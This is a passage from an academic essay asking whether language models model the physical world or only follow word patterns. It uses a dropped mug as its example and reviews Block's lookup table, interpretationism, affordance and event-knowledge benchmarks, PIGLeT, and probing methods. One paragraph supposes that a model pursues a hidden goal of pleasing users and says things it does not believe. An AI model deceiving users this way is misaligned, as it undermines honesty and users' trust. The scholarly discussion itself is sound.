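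*Real Patterns* does not discuss Block's machine, but its criterion applies to the data, which here is the conversation. Attributing beliefs and desires would compress a transcript of the machine imitating Aunt Bertha as well as it would compress a transcript of Aunt Bertha herself. Dennett also says it can be rational to ignore good evidence about which process produced a pattern and use the simplest description. This suggests treating the lookup machine as a believer, which many people will find hard to accept.

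An interpretationist can soften this result in two ways. They can say that Block's lookup table is physically impossible, so any real system that talks sensibly for an hour must use a process that needs less storage. Or they can attribute the beliefs to the programmers, since the best explanation of the pun includes the person who thought of it. But both replies rely on facts about how the behaviour was produced, so an interpretationist who gives either one accepts much of what Block argued.

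Interpretationists also disagree about how far behaviour determines what a person believes or intends. Davidson compares rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett, by contrast, thinks two interpretations could be equally reliable over the long run and still disagree about important cases, such as whether a woman called Ella intends to kill herself, with no further fact to make one of them correct. A network's outputs might similarly fit both "it believes that mugs break" and "it expects people to write that mugs break", and Dennett's view allows that no further fact makes either one correct.

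Other theories of belief give the inner process a role. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs must correspond to structures in the brain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. A theory that defines belief by dispositions alone implies that such agents can have beliefs. A psychofunctionalist, who defines belief by its role in a detailed scientific psychology, may deny this because the agents' inner workings differ so much from ours.

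None of this settles whether a system has a model of mugs. An interpretationist could say that the lookup machine believes mugs break while accepting that nothing inside it represents a mug.

### Judging language models by what they do

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models behave consistently enough to have beliefs and desires on an interpretationist view. The experiments they cite include the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the second role. They find such behaviour suggestive, but small differences in wording also changed the models' answers a great deal. If a model predicts breakage when someone "drops" a mug but not when she "lets go of" it, there may be no stable belief to attribute.

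Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second reply could make the theory untestable, since a hidden goal could explain almost any inconsistency. They conclude that the data are inconclusive. Their evidence comes from models available by 2024, and later models may be more stable.

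Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are much more confident. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and infer that it has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, because these normally go together. They treat this behaviour as strong evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in, so they think Block's machine doesn't undermine their argument. If we see Jones holding a knife over a corpse, they argue, the mere possibility that he is innocent gives us no reason to doubt his guilt. A sceptic would have to identify something Block's machine lacks, show that minds require it, and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

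This is a good answer to an alternative that is merely possible. But training on text could really produce a network that relies on associations between words, so that alternative deserves more weight. Similarly, the evidence against Jones would be weaker if actors often rehearsed murder scenes in that room.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are extremely good at detecting minds, and would put their success rate well over 99%. They say that ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced a psychiatrist's replies from keywords, fooled people only briefly if at all. Block was more struck by how well it worked, and mentions that its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. People acquired their record at detecting minds when almost everything that talked was a person, so that record is weak evidence about machines trained on human writing. *Chatbots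 Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* also accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions.

### A table and a model of 20,000 falls

The difference between storing answers and modelling is easier to measure in an invented world. One with 40 objects, 10 heights, 10 surfaces and 5 conditions (such as empty, full or wrapped in a towel) has 40 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 20,000 possible falls, and the object breaks in 30% of them.

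A lookup table needs 20,000 entries, one for each fall. A model could instead store 40 numbers for the objects' brittleness, 10 for the heights, 10 for the surfaces' hardness and 5 for the conditions, for a total of 65. It also needs a rule, which is to add the four numbers for a fall and predict breakage if the total is above a threshold. Suppose this imaginary world follows a rule of that form exactly.

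Both systems now learn from 2,000 falls chosen at random. The table stores these outcomes and answers "no" to everything else. It is right about all 2,000 falls it has seen and about 70% of the other 18,000, since roughly that share end without breakage:

(2,000 + 0.7 × 18,000) / 20,000 = 14,600 / 20,000 = 73%.

Answering "no" every time would already score 70%, so storing 2,000 outcomes adds only three points.

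The model can do better because each number applies to many falls. The mug appears in about 50 of the observed falls and the tiled floor in about 200. Even if no mug has fallen on tiles from a particular height, the model can use what it learned about mugs from their falls on other floors and about tiles from the falls of plates and jars.

We can also calculate how likely the model is to be accurate across all falls. If each of its 65 numbers has 256 possible values, there are 256<sup>65</sup>, or 2<sup>520</sup>, possible models. A model that is wrong about at least a fifth of all falls has a chance of at most 0.8<sup>2000</sup>, or about 2<sup>−644</sup>, of being right about all 2,000 randomly chosen falls. The sum of these chances over all 2<sup>520</sup> models is less than 2<sup>−123</sup>. So a model that fits every observed fall is almost certain to be right about more than 80% of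 all falls, and it may do much better.

The same calculation gives no such assurance for tables. There are 2<sup>20,000</sup> ways to fill in the table, and 2<sup>18,000</sup> of them fit all the observed falls but between them give every possible combination of answers for the rest. Compression matters mainly because a short description that fits a large amount of varied data is unlikely to do so by luck, so it will probably fit new data from the same source. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the simpler example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which cannot answer 13 × 12, whereas a procedure for multiplying can.

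The model's advantage depends on the world and on the sample. If a rubber mat protects glass but not china, adding separate numbers for object and surface may give wrong answers, and the model needs a more complicated rule. If a coin toss had decided the outcome of each fall, no short rule would fit, and the observed falls would not help predict the others. If none of the 2,000 falls was onto carpet, the sample gives no evidence of how hard carpet is. The model also can't do better than a table that contains all 20,000 outcomes.

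### What the difference consists in

Before the table is complete, its behaviour differs from the model's, because the two give different answers about falls they haven't seen. Real networks can show this difference during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network trained on a form of addition. At first it answered all its training problems correctly but did badly on new ones, and later it learned a general method.

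Once someone fills in the last entry, both systems give the same answer to every question, as in Block's thought experiment. But they still respond differently to changes in their parts:

| Change | Complete table | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Alter one stored item | One answer changes | Raising the mug's brittleness can change the answers to any of its 500 falls |
| Add a 41st object | Needs 500 new entries | Needs one new number |
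| Replace the tiles with a softer floor | May need up to 2,000 corrected entries | Needs one changed number |

These are facts about what the systems would do, but Block counts only responses to inputs as behaviour. To find them, someone has to alter the machine itself, as researchers can do with a neural network. An interpretationist can accept that the difference is real and still deny that it matters to whether either system has beliefs.

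The explanation of their success also differs. The table is right about the mug because someone observed that fall and recorded the result. This explains each answer separately, but it explains why the answers fit together only by referring to whoever filled in the table. The model is right about a fall nobody observed because its numbers correspond to the brittleness of the objects and the hardness of the floors, and its rule combines them correctly. Part of the explanation for why it is right about mugs on tiles therefore also explains why it is right about jars on tiles.

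### When word patterns are compressed

The example also shows a problem with the contrast between modelling mugs and following word patterns. If the pattern system adds its word weights, it does the same arithmetic as the 65-number model. The mug's number could equally be its brittleness or the strength of the association between "mug" and "broke". Calling such numbers "word patterns" describes what the system learned them from, but not how it uses them.

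The two would begin to differ if the number were used for other predictions. An association between "mug" and "broke" helps to predict one word. A representation of brittleness could also help to predict what happens when someone hits the mug with a hammer or packs it badly for a move. If the system represents the mug as an object, it should still have that information when the text calls the mug "her brother's wedding present", and it should update the representation once the mug is in pieces. A system with enough of these abilities has become a model system, even if it began with only associations between words.

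Compression can favour this development, since reusing one number saves storage. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that some internal grasp of physics would help a network predict the words in physics textbooks. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* argues that human learning about the environment can be understood as extracting compressible patterns from sensory data. So a system that finds patterns may also be building a model.

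A language model compresses text, which is an uneven record of what happens to mugs. People probably write more often about dropped mugs that break than about ones that bounce, so a network has to learn what writers find worth mentioning as well as what happens to china when it falls. Where simple associations predict the words well enough, training puts little pressure on the network to learn more.

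A sceptic can also accept that language models are not lookup tables. Millière and Buckner note that the models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise, which *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures in bits. They describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who says that the models interpolate, doing well on cases similar enough to their training examples but failing to generalise reliably beyond them. In the invented world, the 18,000 unseen falls involve familiar objects, heights and surfaces, so success there might require only interpolation. Drops from much greater heights would be a harder test.

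Another sceptical reply is that a model need not be intelligent. Block thought that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, although he could not say exactly what that richness was. Sixty-five numbers and a rule for adding them presumably lack it too. Even if a network contains a number that rises and falls with the brittleness of the object in the story, the sceptic can ask whether that number represents a property of mugs or only a regularity in sentences about them.

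## Testing predictions that stored word patterns would get wrong

The sentence about the mug on the tiles is a poor test because the pattern system and the model system both continue it with "broke". To distinguish them, a test needs a case where the physical facts lead to one answer and the usual word patterns lead to another, or to none. The standard method is to use a minimal pair, which is two versions of a sentence that differ in one physical fact but are otherwise worded as similarly as possible. To pass, a system must change its answer when that fact changes.

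A test that only adds one word to the prompt is often too easy. A model should predict that "a rubber mug" will bounce, but stored associations could also produce that answer, because "rubber" and "bounced" occur together in text. A better test compares two prompts that use nearly the same words but relate them differently.

### Five pairs about mugs

| Case | Two versions | Right answers | What a pass rules out |
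|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber mug | "The mug is rubber and the plate is china. She drops the mug on the tiles." / "The mug is china and the plate is rubber. She drops the mug on the tiles." | It survives / it breaks | Adding up the associations of the words, which are the same both times |
| Mattress | "She carries the mug past the tiles and drops it on the mattress." / "She carries the mug past the mattress and drops it on the tiles." | It survives / it breaks | Predicting from "mug" and "drops" without working out where the mug lands |
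| Already broken | "She smashed the mug with a hammer and then dropped it on the tiles." / "She dropped the mug on the tiles and then smashed it with a hammer." Could it hold coffee just before it fell? | No / yes | Keeping no record of the mug's condition as the story goes on |
| Orbit | "Back from Houston, an astronaut lets go of a mug in orbit." / "Back from orbit, an astronaut lets go of a mug in Houston." Where is it a second later? | Beside her hand / on the floor | A rule that whatever people let go of falls, and a rule that any mention of orbit means floating |
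| New word | "A dax is a glass cup and a florp is a rubber one. She drops the dax on the tiles." / The same, but she drops the florp. | It breaks / it survives | Looking up what usually follows the cup's name, since neither name has a history |

None of these pairs rules out the use of stored word patterns. A store that keeps track of word order could contain the pattern "X is rubber, she drops X, X bounces" and pass the first one. Combining conditions makes the test harder to pass this way. For example, a cracked dax can still shatter if an astronaut throws it at the wall of the space station, because it keeps its mass in orbit. A system that has learned only that nothing falls in orbit could miss this. Nobody has written most such combinations down, so stored stories could hardly explain success on a large random sample of them, though a big collection of rules of thumb might.

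### Drying your feet with a shirt

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, built a test of this kind for latent semantic analysis (LSA), a much simpler system than a language model. LSA counts how often each word occurs in each of many thousands of passages, then compresses the counts into a few hundred numbers per word. Words that occur in similar passages get similar numbers. LSA measures this similarity with a cosine, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated words.

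In one of the 18 scenarios, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and needs to dry his feet. Depending on the version, he uses his shirt, his glasses or his towel. A shirt would work and glasses wouldn't, but LSA doesn't distinguish between them. Across the scenarios, the average cosine between the object and a key word in the sentence was 0.06 for both the workable and the useless objects, and 0.25 for the usual ones, such as the towel. Twenty-four students rated how much sense the sentences made from 1 to 7. Their average rating was more than 4 for the workable objects, less than 1.5 for the useless ones and more than 6 for the usual ones.

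An affordance is something an object allows a creature to do with it. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. Glenberg and Robertson argued that people understand a new sentence by working out whether the affordances of the things it describes fit together. They also argued that symbols defined only by other symbols could not, even in principle, capture the meaning of new situations.

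Their experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. They chose objects that LSA scored about the same, so LSA was bound to fail. The students' ratings show that people know something LSA does not extract from text, but another system might extract it from the same text.

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the 18 scenarios to the neural language models BERT, RoBERTa and the much larger GPT-3. Their main comparison used surprisal, which, like the training penalty, is higher when a model assigns a word a lower probability. For BERT and RoBERTa, surprisal did not differ reliably between workable objects, such as the shirt, and useless ones, such as the glasses. For GPT-3, it was higher for the useless objects.

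Jones and colleagues also collected new ratings from 123 students. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in these ratings, while knowing whether the object would work explained 34%. They concluded that people draw on something the models lack, which might be bodily experience but might also be innate concepts or an ability to reason step by step.

The comparison probably understates what GPT-3 had learned. Surprisal measures how likely people are to write a sentence, and hardly anyone writes about drying their feet with a shirt, although doing so makes sense. A text predictor that knew everything about shirts would still give that sentence a low probability.

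Two of the researchers behind these tests later described three items in an article for The Conversation. GPT-3 had ranked a stone above a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin above a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun above a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair. Its successor, GPT-4, got all three right. The article suggests that GPT-4 may have learned from earlier inputs or benefited from its greater size and training on images.

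Language models may have seen the test items in training, because Glenberg and Robertson had put all their materials on a public website. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, report that researchers at a workshop worried that even GPT-3 had trained on them. Jones replied that there was no way to know, but that AI systems had done worse on other tests once developers removed the test items from the training data. A correct answer to an old published item is therefore weak evidence that a language model has a model of shirts or mugs.

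New test items avoid this problem. GPT-4 answered that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off. This is wrong, because the cup becomes a tube, while the bulb has only one opening whichever end is cut off. It looks like the mistake a system relying on stored word patterns would make, since people often write about cups holding water. But it is one answer from one 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

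### Hiding the object's name

Another weakness of affordance tests is that if a question names a knife, a system can answer "cutting" from the name alone. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns the test into a game of twenty questions in which the player never learns what the object is. The player gets eight possible uses, such as "pierce through" or "conduct heat", and has to find the one that fits by asking yes-or-no questions about material, shape, size and surface. The 1,009 games cover 454 objects and 59 uses.

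Random guessing would succeed one time in eight, or 12.5%. Five people who played a sample of the games averaged 64.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 language models, at 45.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 41.3% and GPT-5 35.5%. The models that were also given the object's name and asked directly for its use scored between 54.6% and 75.6%, far above their results on the same games with the name hidden.

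Jiang and colleagues see this as evidence that models can answer by recalling links between names and uses. That may be right, but a name also conveys the object's properties all at once. Even a person who understands knives very well would do better if told "it's a knife" than if she had to ask questions to find out that the object has a blade.

The game also requires skill at asking questions. After about the fifth question, the models' questions did almost nothing to narrow the options. In one game DeepSeek-V4-Flash had learned enough to pick "pierce through" by its third question, but it used all twenty. The low scores therefore reflect both ignorance of objects and poor strategy, so they don't measure either one directly. Some ignorance seems to be involved, because written rules linking properties to a use raised every model's score, by 17.7 points on average, in games where the rules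 covered the right answer.

A small extra experiment comes closest to the rubber mug example. The researchers rewrote the properties in 30 games, for example by making a bladed tool soft and flexible, and kept the tool's original use among the answer options. Four models did about as well as before and chose the original use in 0% to 16.7% of the games. This is evidence against the idea that they simply recalled what such tools are for. The evidence would be stronger if the games had named the tools, since a tool's name is what would most strongly steer a system relying on word patterns towards the original use.

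*CreativityBench* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier tests, which mostly cover an object's attributes or usual actions. It instead tests whether a system can work out a new use for a tool from the tool's parts and their properties. Both tests date from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

### What makes something a mop

Knowing a mug's affordances, or what a person can do with it, differs from knowing what will happen to it. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, someone pointed out that we can predict the moon would melt if it fell into the sun, although nobody could handle either. Causal knowledge may be more basic than knowledge of affordances.

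Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, tested for causal knowledge directly. They used a psychological theory in which the meaning of a word like "mop" includes a small causal model with four factors: the maker's purpose, the object's physical structure, the user's goal and the user's action. The structure and the action directly determine whether the floor ends up dry. The purpose and the goal affect the result mostly through the structure and the action, so they should make little difference once those two are known.

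In the basic story, Jane makes an object out of thick cloth and a four-foot stick to wipe up a spill, and John later presses the cloth end against some water. Each of the other versions spoils one factor, for instance by replacing the cloth with plastic bags. After each version, the system has to judge whether John probably wiped up the water, whether the story illustrates what a mop is for, and whether "mop" is an appropriate name for the object. Similar stories involve a pencil and a whistle.

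When GPT-4 used the same seven-point scale as people in a 2004 study, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.92 with theirs, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. With yes-or-no answers, the correlation was 0.88. Whether people call the thing a mop depends far more on its physical structure than on the other factors. The theory had not predicted this, but GPT-4's answers showed the same pattern.

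GPT-3's correlation was nearly as high, at 0.81, when it gave yes-or-no answers, but it got only four of the six key comparisons between direct and indirect causes right, and guessing would average three. Its correlation also depended heavily on how the researchers presented the stories. It fell to between 0.28 and 0.5 under five other methods, so testing with only one method could have made GPT-3 look either fairly competent or poor.

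GPT-4's result is better evidence of causal knowledge, but this test controls the wording less strictly than the one about Erik's feet. "Cloth" probably occurs near "wipe" more often than "plastic bags" does, so word associations could partly explain the right answer. The stories had also been in print for nearly two decades. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to treat success on such tests as evidence that a system processes words as people do.

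### Impossible and merely unlikely events

Swapping two nouns in a sentence can change its meaning while keeping its words the same. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared the probabilities that five models, from BERT to MPT, gave to the two sentences in each of 1,215 pairs. In most pairs, both sentences contain the same content words. The models almost always preferred "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, on pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where the second event is unlikely but possible.

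The first result rules out a system that ignores word order, but it doesn't require much knowledge of events, because knowing that buyers are people is enough. No such simple rule separates nannies from boys, since both are people and either could teach the other. Whether a mug breaks is mostly this second kind of question. A china mug bouncing off tiles would be surprising, but no rule about what can be the subject of "bounced" excludes it.

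Kauf and colleagues also tested how well the models' preferences held when the sentences were reworded. The preferences carried over well from active to passive sentences, but less well to sentences with similar meanings, such as "The instructor purchased the computer". The scores reflected superficial features of the sentences as well as plausibility. However, some of the models' errors were on pairs where people's judgements were also unclear, so not every error is a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

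Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, used 70 phrases, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. In one example, a cake is baked inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. When 149 people sorted the phrases into these four categories, they agreed with the researchers' labels for 96% of the probable events, 55% of the improbable, 63% of the impossible and 83% of the inconceivable. Models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families gave the four categories clearly different probabilities, and these probabilities broadly predicted how likely people said the events were.

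The exception was at the bottom of the scale, where people rated the freezer and the sigh as equally unlikely but the models gave the two kinds of ending different probabilities. So a model's probability for a sentence also reflects how well the words fit together, and a tester can't treat that probability as the model's estimate of how likely the event is.

### Pairs of pairs

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed a benchmark that partly removes this problem. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences. Filled in with a mug, one of their templates reads:

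- Context 1: Ali dropped the mug. Context 2: Ali lifted the mug.
- Target 1: The mug is moving toward the ground. Target 2: The mug is moving away from the ground.

The model earns half a point if Target 1 is more probable after Context 1 than after Context 2, and half a point if Target 2 is more probable after Context 2 than after Context 1. Suppose a model gives Target 1 a probability of 0.0004 after "dropped" and 0.0003 after "lifted", and gives Target 2 a probability of 0.0001 after "dropped" and 0.0002 after "lifted". Target 1 is more probable in both contexts, perhaps because "toward the ground" is a more common phrase. The model still earns the full point, because each comparison uses the same target sentence, so how common that sentence is in general doesn't affect the score.

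The benchmark has 4,374 items in 11 areas, from social relations to the behaviour of materials. People averaged 0.95, and the best of 20 openly available models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 0.80, where guessing would earn 0.5. The models did best on social interactions, averaging 0.86, and worst on spatial relations such as left and right, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.96 for people. The models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

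A program that only compared the word vectors of contexts and targets scored 0.39, worse than guessing. This suggests that word similarity offers few clues to the right answers. But the language models did better where this program did better, while people's scores showed no such link, so the models were probably still using some clues in the wording. Changing the names and objects in the templates, which shouldn't matter, moved the scores of two models by as much as 0.07. The human scores aren't a perfect standard either, since many people wrongly accepted that a bakery north of Chao is south of him once he turns around.

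Ivanova and colleagues also asked the models to rate each combination from 1 to 5. This nearly always gave worse results than comparing probabilities, and models commonly gave every item the same rating. If ties count as failures, MPT-7B scored 2% on the rating task, although its probabilities distinguished good combinations from bad about as well as those of a model ten times its size. MPT-7B had the information but couldn't use it to fill in a rating scale, so anyone who saw only its ratings would have concluded that it knew almost nothing about the world.

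To keep the items out of future training data, the researchers put them behind an access form and locked the templates in password-protected files. Users must also agree to report any training on the items. These measures make accidental exposure less likely but can't prevent it.

### A system that learned about mugs before reading about them

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) built *PIGLeT*, a system close to the imagined model system, with one part that predicts what happens to objects and another that handles English.

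The first part learned from THOR, a simulated home in which a robot can pick things up, heat them, fill them, slice them and throw them. THOR describes every object by 42 attributes, including its size, its temperature and whether it is broken. A program carried out tasks in the home and recorded 280,000 changes, and the network learned to predict them in four steps:

1. It turns the attributes of each object into a vector.
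2. It turns the action, together with the names of the objects involved, into another vector.
3. It combines these vectors to compute a new vector for each object as it will be after the action.
4. It decodes the new vectors into attributes again.

In this way it learned, for example, that glass cups break when thrown and plastic ones don't.

The second part is a small language model trained on Wikipedia and books. It turns a sentence like "The robot throws the vase" into an action vector for step 3. To connect the two parts, the researchers used only 500 interactions paired with English descriptions, and they left out 30 kinds of object, including mugs. The first part had trained on mugs in the simulator, but no training example paired a simulated mug with an English sentence about it.

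In the test, the system received the objects' attributes and an English sentence describing an action, and had to predict the attributes after the action. A prediction counted as correct only if every attribute of the object was right.

| System | All test objects | Described in training | Not described in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGLeT | 81.1% | 83.8% | 80.2% |
| T5-11B | 64.2% | 79.5% | 59.1% |
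| GPT-3 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 21.4% |
| Copying the starting attributes | 25.5% | 29.9% | 24.0% |

T5-11B, a language model roughly 100 times PIGLeT's size, had learned from text alone before the researchers trained it further on the same 500 examples. It was nearly as good as PIGLeT on objects with English descriptions in training, but about 20 points worse on the others. GPT-3, which got only a few examples in its prompt, did worse than a program that assumed nothing would change.

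This comparison doesn't show that text is insufficient, because T5 never had the 280,000 simulated interactions. Those clearly mattered, since PIGLeT scored only 10.4% without them on a separate set of examples. The separate model of objects seems to have helped as well. Another system received object vectors from PIGLeT's trained first part but had to work out the effects of actions inside its language model, and it reached 53.9%.

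The overall score is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts breakage. PIGLeT correctly predicted whether an object ends up broken 99.0% of the time, T5-11B 98.1% and the copying program 94.8%. These scores are all high because most objects in the test stay as they were. PIGLeT's lead in the overall score comes largely from other attributes, such as size.

The books and Wikipedia articles used to train PIGLeT's language part still contained the word "mug", so the researchers trained another version after deleting every sentence that mentioned any of the 30 objects. "Mug" and its variants alone occurred more than 20,000 times in the original text. The new version predicted 80% of the changes to mugs correctly and beat T5-11B overall, though it scored about 7 points lower than the ordinary PIGLeT on the 30 objects.

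The new version of PIGLeT shows that a system can predict what happens to simulated mugs without any stored associations for the word "mug". The result is weaker evidence that the system had worked out what "mug" means. The test supplied the attributes of at most two objects, so a system that understood "empties" could often have identified the mug by elimination. A text-only language model is in the opposite position, because it has read about mugs but has never dealt with one.

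PIGLeT was much worse at describing its predictions. People rated how faithful its sentences were to what had happened, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average was 0.22, compared with 0.15 for a small version of T5 and 0.71 for sentences written by people. In one example, the robot fills a mug with coffee. PIGLeT predicted the new attributes correctly, but its sentence left out the coffee. A tester who read only the sentence would have thought the prediction was wrong. Zellers and colleagues could check it because they had built in a decoder that turns the object vectors back into attributes. An ordinary language model has no such decoder, so researchers have to find their own way to read what its internal states represent about the mug.

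## Looking inside a language model for the state of the mug

At each word, the internal state of an ordinary language model is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of them labelled "broken". Researchers train a probe on these numbers to find out whether they record the mug's condition. They then change the numbers to see whether the model's text changes to match.

### Reading the mug's condition, then changing it

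Applied to the mug, the method has six steps:

1. Choose a fact with a clear answer, here whether the mug is intact or broken at the end of a short story. Write the stories in pairs that share their words, such as one in which she carries the mug past the tiles and drops it on the mattress, and one with the two surfaces swapped. A probe then can't succeed just because broken mugs and the word "tiles" go together.
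2. Run the network on each story and save its internal state, h, at the final full stop. Leave the network's parameters alone, so that the experiment doesn't itself teach the network about breakage.
3. Train a linear probe on most of the stories. It computes p(broken) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>), where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Test it on stories with new wordings and new objects, which rules out a probe that has memorised its examples.
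4. Train the same kind of probe on random labels, on an untrained copy of the network and on the words alone. If these controls do nearly as well, the first probe's success reveals little about what the network learned.
5. Take a story in which the mug survives and add a multiple of w to the internal state, so that h′ = h + αw. Let the network continue the story. "She drank from it" should become less likely and "she swept up the pieces" more likely. If so, the network was using the information and not merely carrying it.
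6. Repeat the edit with random directions of the same length, and check that other facts, such as the mug's colour, stay the same. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect.

The edit adds αw to h, which raises the score w·h + b by α|w|², where |w| is the length of w. If a story has a score of −2, the probe gives a 12% chance that the mug is broken. Setting α to 4/|w|² raises the score to 2 and the probe's estimate to 88%. This guarantees a change only in the probe's estimate, so the experiment must test whether the network's next words change too.

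### When the probe does the work

A successful probe is weaker evidence than it seems. A network computes its internal states from the text, so they can't carry more information about the mug than the text does. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), they carry just as much, under the mild assumption that, roughly, different sentences produce different states. A strong enough probe could therefore recover the story from the internal states and itself infer that the mug broke.

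The same paper argues that researchers should always use the best probe they can get, because in terms of information there is no difference between finding a property and learning to compute it. But the mug question depends on whether the model's state stores only the words of the story or also marks the mug as broken. Both kinds of state can carry the same information, so this measure can miss the difference. A weighted sum is enough to read the outcome from a state that marks the mug as broken, but usually not from one that stores only the words.

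In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to read each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "mug" might always have tag 17. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

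A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute more complicated functions, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Although the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, the second could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words.

A control is useful only if a probe trained on it can still use the suspected shortcut. In stories about mugs, breakage tends to come late, so a probe for breakage might only be detecting how far the story has progressed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states from step-by-step reasoning help the model recover a right answer, and early states help more often than late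 ones. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so that position remains just as predictive. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A probe may also rely on word associations. In several experiments, probes read facts about the world from a language model, such as where a city is or when a person lived. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats four similar published analyses with static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. If a probe can read a city's location from static embeddings, reading it from a language model is not evidence of anything beyond word associations. The mug's condition is a better target in this respect, because the static vector for "mug" is the same before and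 after the fall.

### Information, use and error

Even if the network has done the work, it may make no use of the result. A printed story also carries the information that the mug broke, but the paper does nothing with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of internal states represents a property:

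- It carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- A particular state can misrepresent the property.

She turns each condition into a test. The first is met if a probe succeeds on new inputs. To test the second, the researcher makes an edit that leaves probes uncertain about the property but barely changes their readings of other properties. The system's output should then get worse in the expected way.

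In Harding's example, a model has to choose a verb after "the man with the children". Suppose it first gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about singular and plural gives 50% to each, the model was probably using that information. If the answer changes to 99% "was" instead, the edit has changed something else. Likewise, erasing the information about the mug's condition should bring the probabilities of drinking from it and sweeping it up closer together. If the story turns to gibberish instead, we can't use the result to judge whether the model was using that information.

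The third test starts from a mistake, such as the network continuing with "she drank from it" after the mug breaks in the story. If the probe reads "intact", and changing only that part of the internal state to "broken" corrects the continuation, then the state had misrepresented the mug's condition. If the probe already read "broken", the error probably arose in a later step.

*Representation in large language models* defends conditions close to the first two but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The correcting edit is worth making either way because it shows which errors come from a wrong internal state.

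No experiment can fully meet these conditions, since nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding accepts that the evidence comes in degrees. She also stipulates the system's task rather than deriving it from the world, so her conditions leave open whether the state is about mugs or about sentences.

### Beakers that the text has emptied

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for the changing states of objects in two text-only models, BART and T5. They used two sets of texts. Alchemy lists the coloured liquid in several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. TextWorld consists of text games in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. After training both models further on these texts, the researchers froze the models and used a linear probe to read the final state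 of each object from the vectors for the words that mention it.

| Source of the answer | Alchemy: beakers fully right | TextWorld: objects fully right | TextWorld: whole scenes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on a network with random parameters | 64.9% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

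The probe clearly picks up something the networks learned, but the margin in Alchemy is only about ten points. Using T5's states, the probe got the contents of every beaker right in 14.3% of cases. The earlier training on general text mattered more than the extra training on the games. Without that earlier training, the probe got only 14.4% of whole TextWorld scenes right.

To test whether the models use the information in their internal states, the researchers wrote two texts with the same opening list. One then described draining the first beaker, and the other described draining the second. The researchers took the internal states from the first text and replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the other text. No single text had produced this combination, which should represent two empty beakers. The share of next instructions that made sense with two empty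 beakers rose from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART.

This is good evidence that the networks used some information in those vectors, but it may not have been the information that the beaker was empty. The transplanted vectors could have recorded that an instruction to drain this beaker came later in the text. A network that had learned not to pour from a beaker after the word "drain" would behave the same way. Li, Nye and Andreas also note that their scenes contain only a few objects.

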